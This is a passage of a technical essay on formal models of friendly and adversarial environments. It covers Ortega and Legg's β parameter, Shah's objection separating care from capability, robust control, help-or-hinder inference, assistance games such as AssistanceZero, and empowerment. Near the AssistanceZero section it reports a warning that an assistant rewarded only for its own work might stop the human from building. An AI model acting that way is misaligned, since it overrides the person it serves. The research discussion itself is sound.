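In Games A and B, the verdict depends entirely on the prior. The beekeeper's choice of R changes Row's payoff by 3 whatever Row does. The formula therefore multiplies his prior odds of choosing R by exp(3β) in Game A and by exp(−3β) in Game B, and neither number depends on Row's strategy. Whatever his β, Row's plans never affect his behavior, so he always looks neutral by the test of the four bandits.

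Suppose he puts the hives by the fence 95 percent of the time. In Game A, he may be a neutral person who would have done so anyway, or a friend with a β of 1 who would otherwise have tossed a coin. In Game B, the same behaviour fits the same neutral person, or a foe with a β of −1 who would otherwise have tossed a coin. It also fits a friend with a β of 1 whose prior was to put them there 99.7 percent of the time, but who holds back a little for the café's sake.

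The environment has no payoffs in this model, so the beekeeper's income from honey can affect his choice only through the prior. If he would always choose R for the money, his prior gives L zero probability, and he will not move the hives, however friendly he is.

### Players who may leak

The environment in this model reacts to what the agent is going to do. Ordinary game theory doesn't allow this when players choose at the same time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already considered a player who "finds out" the other's strategy. The theory of translucent players, in which each player's plans may leak, develops that idea without classifying any player as friendly, neutral or adversarial.

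Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms that can each sue the other or leave it alone. Suppose that suing earns a firm 1 and being sued costs it 20. Suing is dominant, as confessing is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its plans with its board, and there is a 10 percent chance that the plans leak. If a firm believes that its rival will sue if it learns of a plan to sue, the firm expects to gain 1 and lose 2 by suing, so it leaves the rival alone. In general, a firm with this belief refrains if the penalty times the chance of a leak exceeds the reward. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain from spying on each other.

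*Translucent Players* (2016) uses a simple form of this belief to explain why people cooperate. A player thinks that if he changes his plan, the other will with some probability detect it and change plans too. The two robbers get 3 each if both stay silent. If one of them confesses, he gets 4 if his partner doesn't notice and 2 if his partner notices and confesses as well. He therefore stays silent if he thinks the chance of detection is above one half.

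Halpern and Pass give each player a belief about which strategies everyone would end up using if she switched hers. They don't model the leaks as moves in the game, because each player could react to a leak, that reaction could leak in turn, and so on without end. A player is rational if she expects that no switch would leave her better off, given how she thinks the others would respond. In ordinary game theory, she thinks they wouldn't respond.

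This means that rationality rules out fewer strategies. Halpern and Pass show that a player can safely discard a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. A robber could get 3 from silence and as little as 2 from confession, so silence can't be discarded. Nothing changes in Games A and B, however, because a leak matters only if it would change what the player who receives it does, and the beekeeper would choose R anyway. R gives the beekeeper 1 and L gives nothing, so L is ruled out. U is then better for Row than D, which leaves only (U, R).

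The example of the firms also shows that a player can react to another's strategy without being friendly or hostile. A firm that sues after a leak is doing what serves its own interests best anyway, and its readiness to react makes its rival behave better. In Ortega and Legg's model, an environment with a negative β uses information about the agent only to harm it. A translucent player uses such information to serve herself, which may leave the other player better or worse off.

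Plans can be fully visible if the players are computer programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither side gains by submitting anything else. But this cooperation fails if the programs differ even slightly. A program that predicts its opponent by running it is more flexible, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without running its opponent, and each program above it copies that action. Ortega and Legg's model has the same circularity, since each player reacts to the other's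 reaction, and they resolve it by looking for strategies that no further reaction would change.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Ortega and Legg's equilibrium most closely resembles quantal response equilibrium, which comes from research on mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Players sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often, and they expect the same of each other. In the usual logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*kU*), where *U* is the player's own expected payoff from that action and *k* is her precision. When *k* is zero, she chooses at random. As *k* grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from various experiments.

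The best response in Ortega and Legg's model has this same formula, except that theirs also includes the prior. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues had already interpreted the logit formula in terms of information in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010), where it describes a player who must give up some utility to work out a more exact strategy.

An explicit prior has at least one advantage over the logit model, whose predictions can change when an option is listed twice. If box 2 is listed under two names, a logit player who sees no difference in payoff will pick it two times in three instead of half the time. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) has a starker example, a coordination game in which the players get $1.80 or $0.90 depending on where they meet and there is also a safe option. Splitting the safe option in two leads the logit model to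 predict that they will meet at the worse place. With an explicit prior, one can divide an option's probability between its two names, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

But the prior also makes the model hard to refute. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game unless the players' errors are restricted much more tightly than its general definition requires. The logit version has such a restriction and leaves only one number to adjust, but the prior in Ortega and Legg's model makes it flexible again. If an environment used every action sometimes against one strategy, then for every β there is a prior that fits its behaviour perfectly. To learn anything about β, one has to observe the environment against at least two strategies and assume that its prior stayed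 the same, as it did for the four bandits.

Sudden jumps also occur in both theories. Wolpert and colleagues studied a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, and found that the number of equilibria changes between one and three as the players' precision varies. If a player's precision falls and later recovers, the pair may not return to the equilibrium they left. Physicists call this effect hysteresis, and *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyzes it for players who learn by trial and error.

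In the two-box game, hysteresis can benefit friends. Suppose an agent with an even prior and an α of 30 has settled on box 1 with bandit B, for a payoff of 0.64. If α falls below about 11, that equilibrium disappears, because the agent no longer follows the bandit closely enough to keep the bandit at box 1, and the two drift to box 2. They stay at box 2 when α recovers, and the agent gets 0.80. Wolpert and colleagues found that gradually imposing and then removing taxes can lead two players to a better equilibrium in the same way, since a tax shrinks a player's payoffs, which in this formula has the same effect as lowering her precision.

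Precision in quantal response equilibrium is never negative, as *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) makes explicit, so no value of it represents an enemy. The model instead represents an opponent as a player with different payoffs. Recent research on agents that learn together also represents opponents through their payoffs, often adding a KL penalty for departing from a reference strategy. In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), each player has its own reward and a penalty for its own departures. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026), one player maximises the value that the other minimises.

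In Ortega and Legg's model, if the priors are uniform, an environment with a β of 2 behaves exactly like a logit player whose payoff is *U* and whose precision is 2. With a β of −2, it behaves like one with the same precision whose payoff is −*U*. The sign of β therefore determines whether the game is common-payoff or zero-sum, and its size determines how well the environment plays. As β falls from positive to negative, the environment gets worse at helping the agent, stops reacting to it at zero, and then gets better at harming it. No value of β produces an environment that shares some of the agent's goals but not others, a gap that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out.

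## Reacting to a strategy and choosing to help

Shah found the formalisation interesting but objected in July 2018 that it seemed odd to give the environment a prior strategy that it can then update. In the reactive model, a somewhat friendly environment would like to help the agent but can't change its strategy enough to do so. Shah instead thinks of a somewhat friendly environment as a group of agents who share some but not all of your goals, so they will cooperate with you up to a point.

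Suppose you are moving house. A friend with a bad back carries one lamp and is sorry he can't carry more. A cousin who is taking over your old flat carries every box down the stairs and leaves you to unpack them alone. Both helped somewhat. But the friend would do everything if his back were cured, while a cousin twice as strong would only get you out of the flat sooner, and you would still have to unpack.

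Ortega and Legg define attitudes by the environment's "ability to react", but they also write about how far it is "willing to deviate" from its baseline, so their wording allows both readings. Because bandit D is better at reacting than bandit C, they infer that it is more adversarial. By that reasoning, a chess grandmaster is more adversarial than a beginner, even if the beginner wants to win just as much.

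### Care and capability as separate numbers

Neither Shah nor Ortega and Legg put the objection into symbols, so the derivation that follows is not theirs. It adds two things to the reactive model. The environment puts an altruism weight λ on the agent's payoff, and it has goals of its own, which give it a value *V*(*z*) from action *z* whatever the agent does. It then chooses its strategy *P* to maximise

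λE[*U*(*z*)] + E[*V*(*z*)] − (1/κ) *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

Here κ is the environment's capability, meaning how far it is able to adapt its strategy towards what it wants. If κ is zero, it has to keep to its prior *Q*. As κ grows, it comes closer to simply doing what it likes best. The calculation that gave the best response in the reactive model now gives

*P*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*) exp(κ[λ*U*(*z*) + *V*(*z*)]) / *N*

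The factor *Q*(*z*) exp(κ*V*(*z*)) doesn't depend on the agent's strategy. Rescale it so that its values add up to 1, and call the result *Q**(*z*). With a new constant *N**, the formula becomes

*P*(*z*) = *Q**(*z*) exp(β*U*(*z*)) / *N**, where β = κλ

This is Ortega and Legg's formula again, with *Q** as the prior. At any one level of capability, the two accounts predict the same behaviour against every strategy the agent could adopt, so no record of play, however long, can distinguish them. The sign of β is also the sign of λ, which counts in the model's favour. But the size of β combines how capable the environment is with how much it cares. A β of 0.5 fits an environment with a κ of 1 and a λ of 0.5, but it equally fits one that is ten times as capable and cares a tenth as much. β is zero both for the friend tied to a chair, whose κ is zero, and for the stranger who can't be bothered,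 whose λ is zero.

The accounts' predictions differ when capability changes. In the two-box game, let λ be 0.5, let *Q* be uniform, and let the environment's own goals favour box 2 by 0.8. If the agent always picks box 1, putting the reward there is worth 0.5 to the environment, since it values the agent's payoff half as much as its own. Box 2 is worth 0.8, so the environment prefers it by 0.3, and its odds of choosing box 1 are exp(−0.3κ). With a κ of 1, the reactive model matches this behaviour if β is 0.5 and the prior puts the reward in box 1 with probability 0.31. The table gives the agent's chance of getting the reward.

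| | Agent always picks box 1 | Agent always picks box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1, or β = 0.5 with the matching prior | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| κ raised to 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| β raised to 5, same prior | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the reactive model, a strong enough friend follows the agent to whichever box it picks. An environment with its own goals cooperates only when those goals allow it. As it grows more capable, it becomes a better partner to an agent that accepts box 2 and a worse one to an agent that insists on box 1. However capable it is, it will not choose box 1 unless its λ is above 0.8.

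The reactive model can still fit the more capable environment, but only if the prior probability of box 1 is lowered from 31 percent to 0.03 percent. The model allows this change, and it makes some sense, because a more capable environment would presumably pursue its own goals better even if it knew nothing about the agent. But Ortega and Legg compare attitudes by changing β while holding the environment's prior fixed, as they do with the four bandits, and anyone who extrapolates that way will expect 0.99 here and get 0.05.

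The disagreement depends entirely on *V*. If the environment had no goals of its own, care and capability would enter the formula only as a product. Raising κ from 1 to 10 would then increase the agent's chance from 0.62 to 0.99 with either box, as would raising β from 0.5 to 5. Nobody could tell by observation whether the environment couldn't do much or didn't care much.

### The beekeeper gets a trolley

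The beekeeper in Game B has goals of his own. With a λ of 0.2 towards the café owner, he still prefers the fence by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Hives are heavy, and without a trolley he tends to leave them where the delivery van dropped them, which is by the fence half the time. They end up by the fence 60 percent of the time if his κ is 1, and 98 percent of the time if somebody lends him a trolley and his κ rises to 10.

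He could also take in her parcels, which adds 1 to her payoff and takes 0.05 from his. On balance he favours doing it by 0.15, so the trolley raises the share of parcels he takes in from 54 percent to 82 percent. The trolley makes him both more helpful and more harmful. This is close to what Shah had in mind, and a single number for friendliness can't represent it. The trolley raises the beekeeper's β from 0.2 to 2. With the prior that fits his behaviour before he had the trolley, the reactive model predicts he will now put the hives by the fence less than 1 percent of the time.

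*V* can be absorbed into the prior only if it doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose instead that the environment gets its own payoff of *c* whenever the agent finds the reward. The same steps then give β = κ(λ + *c*), which adds the environment's care for the agent, λ, to their shared interest, *c*. The two drivers on the narrow road would look like friends because they both want to avoid a crash. An environment that earns money from the agent's mistakes would look like a foe even if it had no spite.

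The agent can separate κ from λ by offering the environment a payoff. If it offers 0.5 for putting the reward in box 1, the log-odds of the environment doing so rise by 0.5κ. In the two-box example, with the agent always picking box 1, the offer raises the chance of a reward from 0.43 to 0.55 when κ is 1, and from 0.05 to 0.88 when κ is 10. An environment with other plans is therefore easier to sway if it is capable than if it is clumsy. Once κ is known, β/κ gives λ, provided the environment has no stake in the agent's success. The reactive model can't include such an offer because its environment has no payoffs.

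### A benefactor who does not react

Another difficulty is that the reactive model classes help as neutral if it doesn't depend on the agent, however generous it is. If a donor decides to put the reward in box 1 in every round and paints a sign on the lid saying so, an agent that can read gets 1 in every round. The friendly Bandit B never gives a predictable agent more than 0.80 on average. Yet the test of the four bandits classes the donor as neutral, because he rewards 100 percent of the picks of box 1 and none of the picks of box 2, and the two rates add up to 100 percent.

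Lighthouses are a real example. People build them to save sailors, but the lamp burns whatever course a ship takes. Someone who buries a landmine is also neutral, because the mine's location doesn't depend on your plans.

A defender of the model could measure the reaction from an earlier point, before the lighthouse was built. The builders knew something about ships, and without that knowledge they would have left the coast dark. Compared with that prior, building the lighthouse is a strong reaction. But the builders reacted to sailors in general, perhaps a century before this ship left port. Whether they count as friends then depends on whose strategy we take them to have reacted to and when, and the formula doesn't determine either.

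A friend can also have a good reason not to react. Buchanan's Samaritan would do better if she could commit herself in advance, as a charity does when it publishes its rules and sticks to them. Under the reactive model, that commitment means the charity is no longer friendly.

An agent that confuses a donor who has already fixed his policy with a neutral slot machine would misjudge only whom to thank. In both cases, it should find out where the reward is and go there, and it needn't worry about being predictable.

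### A foe and a cautious planner

The formula for a foe also fits an agent that has no foe, only doubts about its own picture of the world. To see this, hold the agent's strategy fixed and let the environment give its best response. Taking logarithms of the best-response formula gives log(*P*/*Q*) = β*U* − log *N*. Substitute this into the objective *J*, leaving aside the agent's own penalty, and the payoffs cancel:

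E[*U*] − (1/β)(βE[*U*] − log *N*) = (1/β) log *N*

The constant *N* is the average of exp(β*U*) under the prior, so the agent's strategy is worth

(1/β) log E[exp(β*U*(*z*))]

with the average taken over *Q*. The environment's reaction has dropped out. What remains is a way of scoring strategies against an environment that always behaves according to its prior, and an agent could use it in an empty room.

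If β is negative, the exponential makes bad outcomes count for more. Against bandit C, always picking box 1 is worth 0.29 by this formula, although its expected payoff under the prior is 0.4. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* shows that when payoffs are normally distributed, the score depends only on their mean and variance; in the notation used here, it is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The agent therefore acts as if it dislikes risk when facing a foe and likes risk when facing a friend. A gambler who likes risk could rank the arms of an ordinary slot machine just as Ortega and Legg's agent ranked those of the friendly four-armed bandit.

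Economists and engineers had reached the formula from the side of caution. Write θ for −1/β, and it becomes

−θ log E[exp(−*U*/θ)]

Hansen and Sargent derive this expression in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* for a decision maker who has a best guess about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. He judges each plan by the worst probabilities he can imagine, with a KL penalty that grows as they move away from his guess. QuantEcon describes whoever picks these probabilities as an "evil alter ego" and traces the formula to work on control theory by Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981. Control theorists call −1/θ, which equals β, the risk-sensitivity parameter. The overlap arises because Ortega and Legg drew on a study of risk-sensitive control, which they credit with suggesting how to formalise friendly and adversarial behaviour.

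Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, extended the equivalence to decisions that unfold over time. They start with a planner who trusts his model, then make him cautious by increasing his aversion to risk, slanting his beliefs towards bad outcomes, or adding a malevolent second agent who tampers with the model. For the same θ and the same starting point, these changes all lead to the same behaviour. They keep the different versions because some are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret. The malevolent agent is a device for finding the weak points of a plan, and nobody in the theory believes it exists.

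The reactive model's equilibrium even fits a planner of this kind better than it fits the victim of a real opponent. For bandit C, the first row of the table shows the equilibrium strategy, and the second shows the strategy that earns slightly more.

| Probability of picking box 1 | Expected reward from bandit C | Score by the cautious formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.515 |

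The score includes the bandit's penalty for leaving its prior. This penalty measures how far-fetched the worst case is, which is useful to a planner who is only testing his plans but not to an agent with a real opponent. So 0.30 is the right answer for somebody who isn't sure how the slot machine works, but not for somebody the machine is observing.

### Who can tell the difference

Caution about probabilities differs from ordinary dislike of risk. The classic demonstration uses two urns of red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. A person who assigns a probability to every draw and cares only about the chance of winning can't have that preference, however much he dislikes risk, because if he doesn't mind which colour he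 bets on, his chance must be one half in both urns.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that Hansen and Sargent's decision maker is warier of uncertainty about the model than of chances he knows. If his choices involve only uncertainty about the model, nobody can distinguish him from an ordinary person with a stronger dislike of risk. Telling them apart requires a second source of uncertainty, such as an urn with a known mixture. The amount he would pay to switch to that urn reveals his θ.

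In the two-box game, the agent's own coin corresponds to the known urn. Suppose the prior is even and β is −1. Picking a box outright scores 0.38 and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so the agent would give up as much as 0.12 to be allowed to toss. An agent with ordinary risk aversion wouldn't give up anything, because it wins half the time either way. But willingness to give up score for a toss doesn't show whether an agent doubts its model or has an enemy, since it would toss the coin in either case.

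Strzalecki also proved that the worst-case planner matches one who averages a curved function of payoffs only with the KL penalty. Ortega and Legg mention that their model could use other measures of distance. With one of those, an adversary would still look like a worst case, but no simple dislike of variable payoffs would reproduce its effect on the agent.

The imaginary adversary behind the agent's own penalty, which α controls, also has a definite strategy. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), the agent first chooses its strategy, and this adversary then subtracts a cost from the payoff of each action. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the costs it imposes, so it concentrates them on the actions that the agent chooses with a higher probability than they have under its prior. Suppose the agent has an even prior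 and an α of 1, and faces the neutral bandit A, which has a payoff of 0.4 for box 1 and 0.6 for box 2. The agent picks box 2 with probability 0.55. The adversary's best reply is to subtract about 0.095 from box 2 and add about 0.105 to box 1, since adding to a payoff reduces its penalty. Both boxes are then worth about 0.505, so the agent can't gain by changing its strategy.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* turns this into a guarantee. If somebody changes the rewards in any way this adversary could, the agent will still get at least the value of its penalised objective, which is 0.505 here. With an α of 30, the agent nearly always picks box 2, and the adversary can lower that box's reward by only about 0.02. The agent then expects a higher reward but has much less protection. In both cases β is zero and nobody is actually changing the rewards.

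The environment's behaviour can show whether an agent has an enemy, even though the agent's hedging can't. A real enemy changes the rewards in response to the agent's strategy, whereas a merely uncertain environment doesn't. This gives Ortega and Legg a fairly good answer when they use β to describe the environment. It doesn't help them when an agent attributes hostility to a simulator's errors, as they suggest it might, because "adversarial" then describes only the agent's own caution.

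### What one number is enough for

Ortega and Legg set out to describe the statistics of a friendly or adversarial environment, given the agent's strategy, the environment's prior and β. They make no claim about what the environment wants, and their answer to Shah would probably begin there. The algebra supports them at any one level of capability, where wanting to help more and being able to help more produce identical statistics. It doesn't support using a β from one level at another, because the prior may change.

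They could add that an agent deciding what to do next only needs to know how the rewards will respond to its strategy, which it can work out from the prior and β. In the two-box example with a κ of 1, the agent should always pick box 2, for a payoff of 0.79, whether the environment is clumsy or half-hearted. The fugitive at the bridges also only needed to know how the rewards would respond. Shah's distinction doesn't affect the choice of strategy in these cases, and a model with fewer parameters is easier to learn from data.

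The reply fails once the agent's choice can change what the environment is able to do. Suppose the café owner has the trolley and the beekeeper asks to borrow it. Her estimate of his β is correct and positive, so if she takes it as a measure of friendliness, she will expect to gain by making him stronger. If she lends him the trolley, he will take in more of her parcels, a gain to her of about 0.28, but he will also put the hives by her terrace more often, a loss of about 1.15.

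## Models of an agent that chooses to help

The café owner who lends out her trolley makes a mistake because she knows how the beekeeper has reacted to her but not what he wants. To predict what he will do with the trolley, she needs a model of his goals and of what he believes about hers. Psychologists have built such models to explain how people recognise help, and computer scientists have built them to design machines that help.

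### Recognising help

Adults who watch shapes move around on a screen readily see one as helping another or getting in its way. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, proposed that people do this by working out which goal would make the movements a sensible plan. A helper in their model receives

λE[*R*] − *c*

where *R* is the other agent's reward and *c* is the cost of the helper's own action. A helper has a positive λ and a hinderer a negative one. This is the altruism weight again, except that the helper has to predict *R* from what the other agent wants and will do next. The same λ can therefore lead it to push the other agent along in one maze and to step out of its way in another.

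Suppose that a boulder blocks a small agent's path to a flower. A large agent can push the boulder aside, at a cost of 1, or stay put, at a cost of 0.1. Clearing the path raises the small agent's expected reward by 1. Ullman and colleagues assume that agents choose by the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, with a precision of 2. If the large agent looks only one move ahead, the formula gives these probabilities:

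| Large agent | Pushes the boulder aside | Stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Helper, λ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Indifferent, λ = 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Hinderer, λ = −2 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its action. If she thought the three kinds of agent equally likely and then sees the boulder move, the probability that the large agent is a helper is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.14 + 0.003), or 86 percent. If the large agent stays put, she learns much less. The probability is then 51 percent that it is a hinderer and 44 percent that it is indifferent.

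Precision plays the role of capability (κ) here, so the observer must either assume its value or see what the agent does with boulders of different weights.

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults, who watched videos of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. Each video stopped at several points, and the viewers chose whether the large agent wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. Ullman and colleagues compared their model with one that used ten movement cues, such as the distance between the agents, with weights fitted to the viewers' answers. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with those answers.

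| Goal | Planning model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model usually detected that the large agent had a social goal, but often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. It also generalised badly: when Ullman and colleagues fitted it only to videos without a movable boulder, its correlation on the videos with one was 0.42. They also tuned the planning model somewhat, by choosing parameter ranges that fitted well, but by the end of the videos the goal it rated most likely matched the viewers' in 23 of 24 scenarios.

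In one video, the small agent is already close to the flower when the large agent pushes it toward the flower and then goes to the tree. Viewers took the push as help, but the model didn't, because a rational helper would have saved its effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with goals they think are hopeless, which a helper in their model has no reason to do. Their large agent has either a social goal or a goal of its own, but not both, so the model leaves out the partial friends Shah had in mind.

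The small agents in these videos have no social goals, but one can nest the formula to cover agents that do. Suppose a bully puts a weight of −2 on a child's reward, and an onlooker puts a weight of 0.5 on the bully's reward. The onlooker then acts as if he put a weight of 0.5 × −2 = −1 on the child's reward, so he helps block her way, although he has nothing against her. If his weight on the bully's reward is −0.5 instead, the product is 1 and he looks like the child's friend. One would have to see what he does when the bully is away to find out whether he is.

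Psychologists have also studied whether babies prefer helpers. In a puppet show by Kiley Hamlin and Karen Wynn, one puppet helped another to open a box and a third got in its way. Afterwards, 75 percent of nine-month-olds reached for the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce this result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment of Hamlin's, done with her detailed advice. Of the 32 infants, 16 chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

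A large multi-laboratory study by Lucca and colleagues also failed to find the preference, according to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. That paper reports finding the preference with a scene about a ball, measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be more sensitive. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews a decade of infant research by a network of more than 200 laboratories, concludes that larger samples alone can't overcome the limits of current methods.

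The evidence that infants prefer helpers is therefore weak. This matters less for Ullman and colleagues' model, which rests on adults' judgments. A baby might also recognise help without caring who provides it.

### A shared goal that only one player knows

The helper in the maze knows what the other agent wants, but most helpers have to find out. Assistance games, which Fern and colleagues introduced in 2014, model this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which a human and an assistant act in the same surroundings and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and can learn more by watching the human.

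Suppose a friend is helping you move house and picks up a crate of books. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it should go to your new flat and a 20 percent chance that it should go to a charity shop. You both get a payoff of 1 if he takes it to the right place and −2 if he doesn't, because somebody has to fetch it back. He could also wait to see where you take the next crate, which would show him your plan but waste some time, or interrupt you to ask.

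| What the friend does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes the crate to the flat | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Waits and watches | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Asks | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

He should ask, or wait if you are out of earshot. Taking the crate to the flat at once is better than waiting only if he is more than 90 percent sure, and better than asking only if he is more than about 97 percent sure.

You gain from his success too, so you have a reason to make your goal clear, for example by putting coloured stickers on the crates. But if red means charity to you and the flat to him, he will take every crate to the wrong place, even though you both want the same outcome. Either meaning would work if you both used it, so the game has more than one good equilibrium. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best equilibrium is computationally intractable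 in general, even when the players' interests are identical, and that earlier algorithms for assistance games perform well in practice but have no proof that they reach the best result. For games of communication, it proposes a learning method in which one player's behaviour is more stable than the other's. With the stickers, you would keep to your colours while he learns what they mean.

An assistance game assumes that the assistant is friendly, since the two players have the same payoff by definition. The model therefore can't show whether an assistant is friendly or explain how it came to share the human's goal.

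Even a perfect friend can do harm if his beliefs are wrong. If you kept all your books the last time you moved, he may be 99 percent sure that the crate should go to the flat, so he will take it there without asking. If you meant it for charity, you both lose 2, and Kosoy's ratio gives him a score of 0. An observer who used Ullman and colleagues' model might well mistake him for a hinderer, because the helpers in that model know the other agent's goal and how the world works. The same mistake could do more harm if he had a van and could move twenty crates.

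Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The goal is to build a house from a plan that only the human can see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one. A standard learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to avoid placing any. Their method, AssistanceZero, instead learns to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

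A simulated player took 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant AssistanceZero, which built 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3 percent and saved the player about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

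The assistant also needs an accurate model of the person it helps. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players that pursued the goal almost optimally predicted people's actions poorly. One of them finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 percent. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of real players. All the houses came from one collection, though, so the assistant had a good idea of what people might want, which a helper outside the experiment may lack.

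Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, rather than for getting the house built. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

### Help without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a helper that doesn't have to guess a person's goal. It tries to increase her ability to control her surroundings, which researchers call her empowerment. Guessing is hard when there are many possible goals, and it fails when the true goal isn't on the helper's list. Du and colleagues describe cases in which their method avoids these failures. Empowerment takes a lot of computation to measure, so they used a substitute: roughly how much the person's final position would vary if she moved at random.

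*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment as the mutual information between the person's current action and the later state of the world. Suppose she stands at a junction and turns left or right equally often. If rubble blocks both corridors, she stays where she is whichever way she turns, and the information is zero. If a helper clears both, her turn determines where she ends up, and the information is 1 bit. If the floor is icy and she slides the wrong way one time in four, the information is only 0.19 bits, so the helper should also salt the floor.

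The paper proves that if the helper looks far enough ahead, increasing this quantity raises a lower bound on the square of the person's reward, averaged over her possible goals. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that she can eventually reach any state. In experiments, the method outperformed earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen.

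The assumption about goals matters because people want some things more than others. If the woman at the junction always turns left, her turn carries no information, so by this measure a helper gains nothing by clearing her way. People also sometimes want fewer options, like a man who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes, or Buchanan's Samaritan.

In the two-box game, suppose the agent picks each box half the time and the only result we count is whether it gets the reward. If the environment always puts the reward in box 1, the agent's pick determines the result, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the environment tosses a coin to choose the box, the agent's empowerment is zero. It is also zero with a perfect friend who sees the pick and puts the reward in that box, because the agent then wins whatever it does. The donor who paints a sign on the lid gives the agent the most empowerment possible.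 A donor who always uses box 1 and tells nobody gives it just as much, because empowerment depends on how the agent's choices affect the result, whether or not the agent knows their effect.

A friendly agent that widens one person's options can unintentionally narrow another's, for example by pushing a boulder out of the first person's way and into the second's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that served one user in grid worlds with a bystander. The bystander lost control over his surroundings in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds. The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability, not only on the layout.

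### Would it have acted differently?

These models assume an agent with goals. A rock can block a leaking pipe as well as a plumber could, but it isn't helping anyone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock wouldn't move if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

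The main example is a mouse on an icy floor. It can go left or right, but it slides the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and lets it learn this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. To check that the mouse doesn't just like the right-hand side, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice.

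A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the lighthouse. The lamp doesn't adapt to anything, but its builders would have put it elsewhere if the rocks had been elsewhere.

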